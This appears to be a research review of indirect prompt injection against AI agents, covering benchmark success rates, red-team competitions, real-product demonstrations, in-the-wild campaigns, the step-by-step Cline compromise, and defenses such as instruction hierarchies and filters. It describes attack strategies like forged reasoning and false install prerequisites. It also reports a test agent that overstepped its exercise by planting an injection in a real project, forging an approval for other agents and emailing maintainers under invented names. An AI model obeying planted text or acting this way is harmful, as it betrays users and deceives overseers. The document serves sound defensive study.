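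The benchmark was also easier than it looked. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent could complete one of the user's tasks, posting a fixed comment on an issue, without reading the description that contained the planted text. In a stronger version, the user asks for one comment if the description mentions a serious loss of data and another if it doesn't, so the agent has to read it. The researchers also replaced a conspicuous title about a "gentleman thief" with titles that fit the content.

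### Can incompetence still protect users?

Agents can now finish much longer tasks. The evaluation organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Most of the attacker's tasks in WASP would take a person minutes.

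The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that errors in the human completion times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put this one between about 12 and 62 hours. METR's long tasks also have answers that software can check, and models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

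Models' performance at work lags further behind benchmark-based estimates. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that these estimates were 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure from inside Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

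These gaps probably don't protect users much. As a rough guide, even a forty-first of 27 hours is about 40 minutes, which is long enough to change an email address or forward a file. Such tasks need little judgment, and it is easy to check whether they worked. An attacker can also accept poor work, since a badly written email still leaks the price negotiations.

In the backdoor experiment by Illendula and colleagues, one hijacked agent completed every step of the attack in up to half of its runs. This is more direct evidence than a time horizon, which measures how well a model does a task it was openly given and so can't show how often a hijacked agent would stop or return to the user's request.

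Few newer tests measure separately how often agents start an attack and how often they finish it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, for example, ran WASP in 2026 but counted an attack as successful once it had diverted the agent. If a hijacked agent's chance of finishing has risen from o1's 19% to the 80% assumed for version C, expected loss has grown about fourfold, even if models obey injected instructions no more often than before.

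### Are more capable models harder to fool?

A more capable model could still be safer overall if it obeyed planted text much less often, and there is some evidence for this. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, six models obeyed planted text in an average of 25% of tasks, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 public injection exploits, including EchoLeak, and the five current models they tested caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. After they revised eight of the tests, mostly to add details missing from the original reports, the older GPT-4.1-mini failed five of them and each current model failed at most four.

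The public exploits are a weak test of general resistance, because developers have had time to train their models against them. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully written attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-5, even though it did best in TRAP. The paper argues that capable models are easier to manipulate because they are better at following complex instructions. It tested only four models, so this explanation is tentative, but the results show that a low attack success rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

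The same study found that an agent's vulnerability can depend on its design as well as its model. Attacks succeeded an average of 91% of the time when agents decided on each step as they went, and 79% when they wrote a plan first. Planning lowered the rate for three of the four models.

Even a model that never obeys planted text can do harm if it has too much power. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents as tests and grouped them by cause. One group, unchecked authority, covers high-impact actions for which a company would normally require approval, a limit or narrower access. The five models they tested caused harm in 29–44% of these tests, compared with 0–28% of tests where the cause was an untrusted instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 29% of the unchecked-authority tests and in none of the untrusted-instruction tests. Because the tests were based on incidents that people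 had reported, these rates don't show how common either problem is in ordinary use. The formula leaves out accidents caused by unchecked authority, so it understates the total harm from giving an agent more power.

A developer can use a more capable model without giving it more power. If version A had a model that completed every attack it obeyed, its expected loss would rise only from $1.64 to $1.83 a year, because the worst it can do is write a bad summary.

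## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

Published rates at which real models obey planted text range from zero to over 90%, sometimes for the same model. The 1% in the last section's formula was invented. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in a web-browsing test, but 91% of attempts succeeded in a coding test. The browsing agent had extra safeguards and faced attacks developed against an older model. The coding agent had no safeguards against injection, and its attacker had practiced on the same scenarios.

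### What goes into a success rate

The table shows how much success rates depend on what testers count as an attempt and as a success. Most of its figures come from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). The last row comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

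| What changes | Model and work | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 3.1% with one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
| Kind of work | Claude Mythos 5, no added safeguards | 0.45% in coding, 29.7% in web browsing |
| Safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8, web browsing | 31.5% without them, 0.08% with them |
| Attacker's training | Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% with an older automated attacker, 19.5% with a newer one |
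| Unit counted | Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 9.3% of attempts, but 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Definition of success | Gemini 2.5 Pro, mixed tasks | About 16% if the harmful action is enough, 8.5% if the agent must also hide it |

The attacker's knowledge matters too, as the businesslike email sent to ChatGPT showed.

The most useful success rate depends on the attacker. Someone who sends one email to each of 10,000 firms cares about the rate per attempt. The contractor has a single target and can edit the delivery schedule every week, so the chance that at least one of many attempts works better measures that risk.

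### One attempt and a hundred

In November 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰), which is fairly close to the measured rate, and 99% of the time in 100, which is far above it.

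The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Suppose attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. The average success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published figures. By 100 attempts, an attack would have succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, so more attempts would add almost nothing.

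Other mixtures would fit the three numbers equally well, so this doesn't show that Opus 4.5 is immune in 37% of scenarios. In some of those scenarios, an attack might succeed on the five-hundredth attempt.

Anthropic found a similar gap when it tested Opus 4.5 on coding tasks with Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its earlier attempts. Shade was built by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. With extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 0.3% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 10% of the time. If each attempt had independently had a 0.3% chance of success, the figure for 200 attempts would have been about 45%.

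A single-attempt success rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. For example, two models could both fail on 4.7% of first attempts. After 100 attempts, the attacker's success rate could be 5% against a model that fails every time in a few scenarios, but 99% against a model that fails occasionally in all of them.

The Opus 4.5 figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which consists of attacks chosen because they had worked on several models. The figures are therefore success rates for unusually strong attacks, and they may cover more than indirect injection. The system card has two charts of the benchmark results, one for indirect injection alone and one that adds direct injection and jailbreaks. Success rates are higher for every model in the second chart. The Decoder's description of the attacks as "very strong" prompt injections could fit either chart.

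### The public competition

The competition, whose results Gray Swan published in March 2026, tested only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Gray Swan designed the 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta.

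Each scenario began partway through a task. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They wrote text for one place an outsider might control, such as an email or a code comment. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the planted text had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

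In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply concealed it. Software checked for the action, and a language model judged the reply.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four trial ones. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. On each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

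These rates include attempts that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit, so this higher figure leaves out many attempts they could see had failed.

Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used tools for work such as shopping, healthcare and finance, 3.1% against agents operating a screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate may be lower because those scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training. Rates also varied widely between models. When the agent operated a screen, attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% against Opus 4.5.

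To test whether attacks transfer between models, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful ones on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the mail assistant uses should therefore practice on the strongest one available. One attack template, which described a simulated world with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

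Forged reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, at 4.3%. Telling the agent to suppress its critical or safety-related thoughts came next at 4.1%, followed by promises of reward or threats of punishment at 4.0%. The gaps are small, and attempts combined four strategies on average, so the ranking doesn't show how much each one contributed. In the reruns, forged reasoning worked 27% of the time, slightly less often than three other strategies.

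Ten of the 13 models ran without thinking, so the competition provides little evidence about how forged reasoning affects a model that is producing its own. The reruns compared the two settings directly only on Kimi K2, where attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without.

**Capability.** More capable models were only slightly harder to hijack. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

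The paper describes its success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since few real attackers can read the conversation or know which tools the agent has been using. That claim is too strong, because the participants were people with limited time, and automated attackers have since done much better in some settings.

### Later rounds of the same test

Gray Swan still runs competitions and collects successful attacks into a benchmark, which developers now use in their system cards. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The first column of figures uses 1,130 attacks from early 2026, and the second adds attacks from a later round, for a total of about 1,800.

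| Model | Early 2026 attacks | With the later round added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The press reported the 2.0% for Opus 5 in July, and Anthropic's card for that model gives the same figure. By September, the figure on the larger set was 4.8%. All three models with results on both sets did worse on the larger one, most likely because the new scenarios and attacks were harder. The setup for Claude models had also changed, with a classifier now passing some requests to an older model. But for Fable 5.1, attacks on this benchmark succeeded about equally often whichever model answered.

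OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the 8.5% figure for Astra. The test covered coding, tool use and operating a screen, so the figure isn't specific to instructions hidden in documents. Astra had its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without their protections against injection, so safeguards can't explain why Fable 5.1 did better. Both companies have since released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

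Fable 5.1 failed mostly on screen-based tasks, where an attacker had a 4.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The chance was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, the setting closest to the mail assistant's work. If the contractor copied a different known attack into the delivery schedule each Friday for 15 weeks, all of them would probably fail against this model.

Astra did better in OpenAI's internal test, resisting 99.79% of indirect attacks. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train the model, so they may have been similar to ones Astra had learned to resist. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, about 3% of scenarios would have at least one success after 15 attempts, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark. Success rates also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection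 Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's previous generation of models rarely failed against direct injection but failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content.

Comparisons like these change several conditions at once. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to present an alternative in which the attack adapts and the tester changes one condition at a time.

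### Rates with and without safeguards

Many of Anthropic's products use probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in the September tests, without and with these safeguards. For the results with safeguards, the browsing tests used auto mode and the others used probes alone. All the models had thinking on.

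| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% → 2.05% | 2.68% → 0.39% | 0.3% → 0.09% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 90.93% → 18.21% | 19.47% → 15.76% |
| Operating a screen | 0.07% → 0.07% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.25% → 1.46% |
| Web browsing | 2.64% → 0% | 2.09% → 0% | 0.28% → 0% |

Both coding attackers are versions of Shade, and they attacked the models in the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the newer, stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The change of attacker alone raised the success rate against Opus 5 by a factor of 34. Opus 5 was safer than Fable 5.1 against the older version but less safe against the newer one.

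Both attackers had also trained on the scenarios in the test, an advantage that real attackers usually lack. Anthropic therefore considers this a stress test and doesn't expect such high rates in ordinary use.

Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths. But the attacker had 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios and still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Probes like these help most when an attacker can make only a few attempts, or when someone is watching for failed ones. They seem to have improved since early 2026. VentureBeat reports that in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, safeguards reduced success within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

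The coding figures for Fable 5.1 partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic sends it any request that a classifier flags as possible hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on a response from Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, since the classifier may have diverted the requests with the most aggressive planted text. But the results suggest that a safeguard against misuse for hacking made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection.

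Gray Swan also corrected an error that affected earlier cards. Some runs labeled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used thinking. In the corrected screen tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.57% of attempts with thinking off and 0.18% with it on.

### Is browser injection close to solved?

Attack success rates against browser agents have fallen quickly. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, with thinking on and no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% on Opus 4.8. The rate for Opus 5 was 3.7%. With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's July test.

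The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents the zero result as a possible solution, but notes that it depends on auto mode and that OpenAI had said the problem may never be fully solved. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Schneier (2026) makes a more modest claim in the title of a post, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

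More than one result supports optimism. In the September version of the test, which had 110 scenarios, auto mode again stopped every attack on Opus 5, and it also stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5. An attacker has to get past both the probes and the classifier, which act at different points. Anthropic also points out that real attackers don't know a target's exact setup, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

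But the zero failures were in Anthropic's products with auto mode on. A developer who built a browser agent directly on Opus 5 would need to add similar protection. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios.

A bigger doubt is whether the attacks were adapted to each model tested. The July card calls the browser test adaptive, but the September card says testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then ran them on newer models. An attack that fails against Opus 5 in such a test might work after a few revisions.

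In November 2025, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking when the model operated a screen, even with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. In its card for Opus 4.6 three months later, it reported a 28.0% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.5, again with thinking and operating a screen.

Fixed tests also become easier as developers learn from them. Gray Swan gave each developer the competition attacks on its models so it could make those models more robust. By 2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark it used for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI had dropped two of its injection tests, because recent models scored close to perfect on them.

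The browser results are good evidence that attacks developed against older models now rarely work on Anthropic's protected browser agents. They are much weaker evidence of how well those agents resist an attacker who can practice against the current model and its safeguards. Neither card includes a browser test with an attacker trained on the test scenarios, as Shade was for coding. In the coding test, 18% of the stronger attacker's attempts on Opus 5 still succeeded with probes on. That test did not include auto mode's second classifier, which might have stopped many of those attempts.

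## What attacks have been seen outside the laboratory?

The success rates above come from tests. They don't show whether criminals use prompt injection or whether it has cost anyone anything, and reports on those questions often mix very different kinds of evidence. Each case below belongs to the highest of four grades that its evidence supports:

| Grade | What the evidence shows | Example with the mail assistant |
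|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A researcher made real software misbehave under the researcher's control | A tester buys the assistant and makes it email a test file to an outsider |
| Attack text in the wild | Someone has planted instructions for agents, but no particular target is known | A scanner finds the contractor's paragraph in a public template |
| Attempt | Someone aimed an attack at a particular person, project or organization | The contractor shares the schedule, and the assistant ignores the paragraph |
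| Confirmed loss | A real target lost data, money or control | The contractor has the price negotiations |

EchoLeak is a demonstration by this standard, since Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

### Demonstrations on real products

Most published cases are demonstrations. Willison described one in January 2026 that closely resembles the mail assistant's problem. When a user of the email program Superhuman asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted message made the program's AI send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's online form. Some of those emails contained financial, legal or medical information. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

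In July 2026, four disclosures within about ten days drew wider attention. They concerned a forged click, a poisoned memory, a cheap backdoor and changing connectors. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) grouped them as four ways to break AI agents that share one flaw. Only the memory attack is clearly indirect prompt injection.

Manifold Security found that another browser extension could start tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension for operating a user's browser. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the software and confirmed the flaw. The other extension needs permission to run scripts on Anthropic's site, where it creates a button and generates a click on it. Claude for Chrome does not check whether a person clicked, so it opens one of nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. By default, the user must approve the task before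 Claude reads anything. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 with the default setting and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

Manifold classifies this attack as indirect prompt injection, but it is closer to Hardy's confused deputy because the attacker can only choose among instructions that Anthropic wrote. The flaw is in the extension's code, and the attack works whichever Claude model the user selects, so a model that never obeyed planted text would be just as exposed.

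Manifold reported the flaw on May 21, along with a second that could switch off permission checks but that outsiders can't currently reach. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and then closed them. It said it was already tracking the first flaw under an earlier report, ClaudeBleed, and that the setting behind the second applied only to tasks the user had already chosen to run unattended. ClaudeBleed was worse because, according to CyberScoop, it let any other extension, even one without special permissions, give Claude hidden instructions. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to the nine tasks. *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (Malwarebytes, 2026) reports the researchers' criticism that the same callers could still make requests within those limits. The relevant code was unchanged in the July 7 release, and Anthropic had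 not issued a patch by July 14.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) most likely made the memory disclosure, in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They attacked personal agents that check their owners' mail and keep long-term notes. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. The attack succeeds only if the email makes the agent save a false memory, keeps the agent's reply from revealing it, and changes what the agent does in a later session.

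The researchers trained a language model to write such emails by having it practice on their own copy of an agent, then tested it on 56 new cases, delivered through a real mail server among harmless messages. The attack met all three conditions in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and Sonnet 4.6. The agent programs were real but ran in a test environment, so the result is a demonstration. It is still worrying because the attacker didn't need to know which model the victim used or what the agent had already stored.

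The cheap backdoor appears to be Katie Paxton-Fear's. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) reports that Paxton-Fear spent under $100 and used ten malicious training examples to make an open-weight model run remote code. This demonstration differs from prompt injection because it changes the model's weights instead of the text the model reads.

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* measured a risk, not an attack, so it has no grade. Connectors link an assistant to outside services such as Slack or Dropbox. The study tracked 2,517 of them from mid-May to the end of June, and 931 changed. Suppliers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and 21 read-only connectors gained tools to create, edit or delete data. By the end of June, 283 connectors were adding their own instructions to the model's context through a feature that none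 had used in early May. Invariant Labs had warned that suppliers could change a tool after a user approved it, and the study shows that they routinely do. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes.

In August, the security company Zenity demonstrated two more attacks. A malicious email made Claude in Chrome extract Gmail data and share a user's Google Drive, and a calendar invitation made Perplexity's Comet browser expose local files and credentials. CTech notes that Zenity had announced $125 million in new funding the same week. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that researchers hijacked AI features in five browser products with a single extension.

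One experiment came closer to ordinary use. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes researchers who used a beacon, code that reports back when installed, to trace some installations on corporate networks to coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The agents belonged to real companies, but the researchers weren't trying to harm them, so this too is a demonstration. One of the researchers said that agents treat suppliers' documentation as "ground truth".

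### Attack text in the wild

People have also planted instructions on public websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google looked for them in a collection of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month, and that both Google and the security company Forcepoint found real examples. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, published examples from live websites. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, these included 22 ways of constructing the text and one page with 24 separate injections. Some of the text was meant to get a scam past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

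In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns with a clearer financial motive (summarized in Mascellino, 2026). In one, attackers imitated the documentation for a Python library and used hidden text to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 license key to fix an error, with instructions for paying a cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, attackers imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative version. Both sites used search-engine tricks to attract visitors.

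Zscaler sent its own agent to the sites, using 26 models. Four made the payment, including versions of Llama and Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but only when they didn't have the real one for comparison. The sites were real, but the payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox, an isolated test environment, so the campaigns count only as attack text in the wild. The first site also tried to cheat human programmers, so it could have made money without fooling any agent.

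Falcon Internet, a vendor, describes a campaign called Miasma that planted malicious configuration files for AI agents in public code repositories. A coding agent that opened such a project could treat the file as a standing instruction and run code that collects passwords and keys. Falcon Internet advises developers who installed packages from an unvetted repository after June 1 to assume that their access tokens are at risk. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that any particular agent leaked anything.

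SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that Check Point, another security company, saw its detections of indirect prompt injection rise about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. That rate would be alarming if every detection were a real attack, since the invented examples in the section on damage assumed that attackers had poisoned only 1 item in 10,000.

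But a detection means only that software flagged some text. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 100 would report a rate of about 1% even if there were no attacks. The increase could come from better detection, more testing by researchers, or more agents reading web pages. Check Point's figure is therefore weak evidence of how often attackers succeed, though a fivefold rise in two months suggests that something changed.

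### Criminal tools

Criminals are at least interested in indirect prompt injection. Proofpoint, an email security company, found tools for it advertised on underground forums and called them "still experimental". *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, July 2026) reports subscription prices from about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) covers the same research, so the two articles report a single finding.

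An advertisement shows that someone hopes to sell a tool, but not that the tool works or that anyone has used it, so it doesn't meet any of the four grades. Sophos, another security company, found that only a limited number of criminals had built generative AI into their tools for deceiving people. That finding is about a different use of AI, but it is a reason not to assume that criminals adopt every new technique quickly.

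### An attempt by another AI agent

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access for a test of their hacking skills, with some of the developers' safeguards turned off. One agent, running Claude Mythos 5, apparently mistook an unrelated software project on GitHub for part of the exercise. According to Willison, it tried to get malicious code into the project. It planted an injection aimed at coding agents in a public issue and left the next AI agent a fake message that the change had been approved. It also emailed the project's maintainers under invented names.

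A suspicious outsider tested the code and warned the maintainers. During the test, the agent briefly had access to the outsider's sandbox. The institute says the attacks failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. The target was a real project, though no human attacker had chosen it.

### Cline: from an issue title to a rogue release

The best-documented loss is the compromise of Cline, the coding tool. The researcher Adnan Khan had found the weakness and reported it to Cline, but the company did not deal with it in time. Willison describes the steps Khan worked out.

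The injection came from the title of a public issue. Cline used Claude Code to sort new issues, and the agent started whenever any GitHub user opened one. The harness inserted the title into the agent's prompt, alongside Cline's own instructions. Even a model that correctly ranked tool results below instructions might therefore have treated the title as part of the request.

An attacker could falsely claim in the title that a tool had failed and that the agent had to install a helper package before continuing. The agent could accept this false prerequisite as an ordinary step in investigating a bug.

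The tool call was a shell command to install the package with npm. Because npm can run a package's setup script automatically, the command let the attacker run any code in the job that sorted issues.

The remaining steps of the attack used ordinary software. The job had no access to the keys for publishing Cline, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that built each night's release. GitHub deletes cached files when the total exceeds 10 gigabytes. The attacker's code could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then save altered ones in their place. The release job would load the altered files, which would steal its publishing keys.

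An anonymous attacker took control of what Cline's users installed by publishing version 2.3.0, which Cline later withdrew. The attacker's only change was to make this version also install OpenClaw, but they could have added something far more harmful.

The same kind of weakness was already public. In December 2025, Aikido Security described agents that received text from public issues while holding access to a project's secrets. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* recounts that Aikido's Rein Daelman demonstrated the problem by using an issue to make an agent in Google's Gemini CLI repository leak access keys. Google fixed the problem within four days. Cline responded more slowly in its own case, and a confirmed loss followed.

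Willison reported in June 2026 that attackers had also taken over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support bot. They asked the bot to link a victim's account to a new email address. This is another confirmed loss, but the attackers hid no instructions in anything the bot read. The bot could change an account's email address without properly checking who was asking.

### What the record misses and exaggerates

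Cline's compromise became visible because the attacker published something. Theft from a mail assistant might leave only a normal-looking message in the sent folder. An attack on memory is even harder to trace, because the harm may come weeks after the email that caused it. Zhang and colleagues point out that personal agents usually hide their tool calls from the user and few people read through an agent's stored notes. A company that finds a theft may also keep it private.

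Web scans also miss some attacks. Google's scan covered blogs, forums and comments but left out social media, and a scan of public pages can't find instructions in private email or shared files. A site can also show its attack only to AI agents. The page that got Claude to spell out a user's personal details appeared only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so another company's crawler would have missed it.

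Counts of attack text can exaggerate the danger, because much of it would never work. In a public challenge that Willison described in June 2026, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had explicit rules against following such requests. Nobody succeeded, but a detector on that mailbox could have reported thousands of attacks. A scanner can also mistake a warning for an attack. Unit 42's report, for example, opens with instructions to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

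Some reports describe a demonstration as if it had caused real losses. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry on Zscaler's findings, states that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". In Zscaler's tests, the company's own agent made the payments.

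## Can training, filters or monitoring stop an injection?

To try to stop an injection, developers can train the model to give tool results less authority than the user, mark or remove suspicious text before the model reads it, or monitor the model and block bad tool calls. All three methods lower attack success rates, but they can also interfere with legitimate work. A filter that deleted every file would stop every injection in a file, so a low attack success rate means little unless we also know how much useful work the model can still do.

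### Training a model to rank its instructions

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the instruction hierarchy formally. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses that the higher-ranked messages allow, and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the next message down. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

So the model follows a lower-ranked instruction only when it is compatible with everything above it. This protects the manager only if a higher-ranked message limits which instructions in a tool result the model can follow. If the mail assistant's system prompt forbids sending files to outsiders, the model should ignore the contractor's instruction. Without such a rule, the formula allows a response that summarizes the week and also emails the negotiations, because that response satisfies every message.

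Models can learn shortcuts from this kind of training, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used simple rules that a short program can check, such as including a certain word or never revealing a PIN. During training, a second model wrote a conflicting message, tried it on the model being trained, and revised it. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model failed those tasks if it refused.

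The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, the model resisted 88.2% of attacks, up from 63.8%, so nearly 12% still worked. False alarms barely changed, with the score on an outside test of harmless requests slipping from 91% to 90%. Science and math scores held up, but the model's win rate in chat against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference from 0.46 to 0.40.

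In most of the tests, a user's instructions conflict with those of the system or developer. For injections in tool results, Guo and colleagues report a near-perfect score on an internal test, but that test used a fixed set of attacks. The study is therefore better evidence about direct injection than about the contractor's paragraph.

### Marking and filtering untrusted text

Spotlighting marks outside text as data, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. A filter is a separate classifier that reads the text first and raises an alarm if it looks like an attack. Ying and colleagues compared all three on AgentDojo, and their results include the cost when nobody is attacking:

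| Defense | User tasks completed, no attack | Success of the strongest fixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 45.1% |
| Sandwiching | 90.0% | 17.6% |
| Spotlighting | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Filter (a small DeBERTa classifier) | 40.0% | 3.6% |

The filter reduced task completion so much because every alarm ended the task. The completion rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that there were about 40 tasks and that the model completed roughly nine fewer with spotlighting.

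Filters also miss many indirect injections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that Meta's PromptGuard 2 detected 37.3% of them and LlamaGuard 27.4%. The paper also tested a general language model as a judge, using four versions of its instructions on 10,054 prompts. One version caught 11% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. Another caught 93% but wrongly flagged 18.9%.

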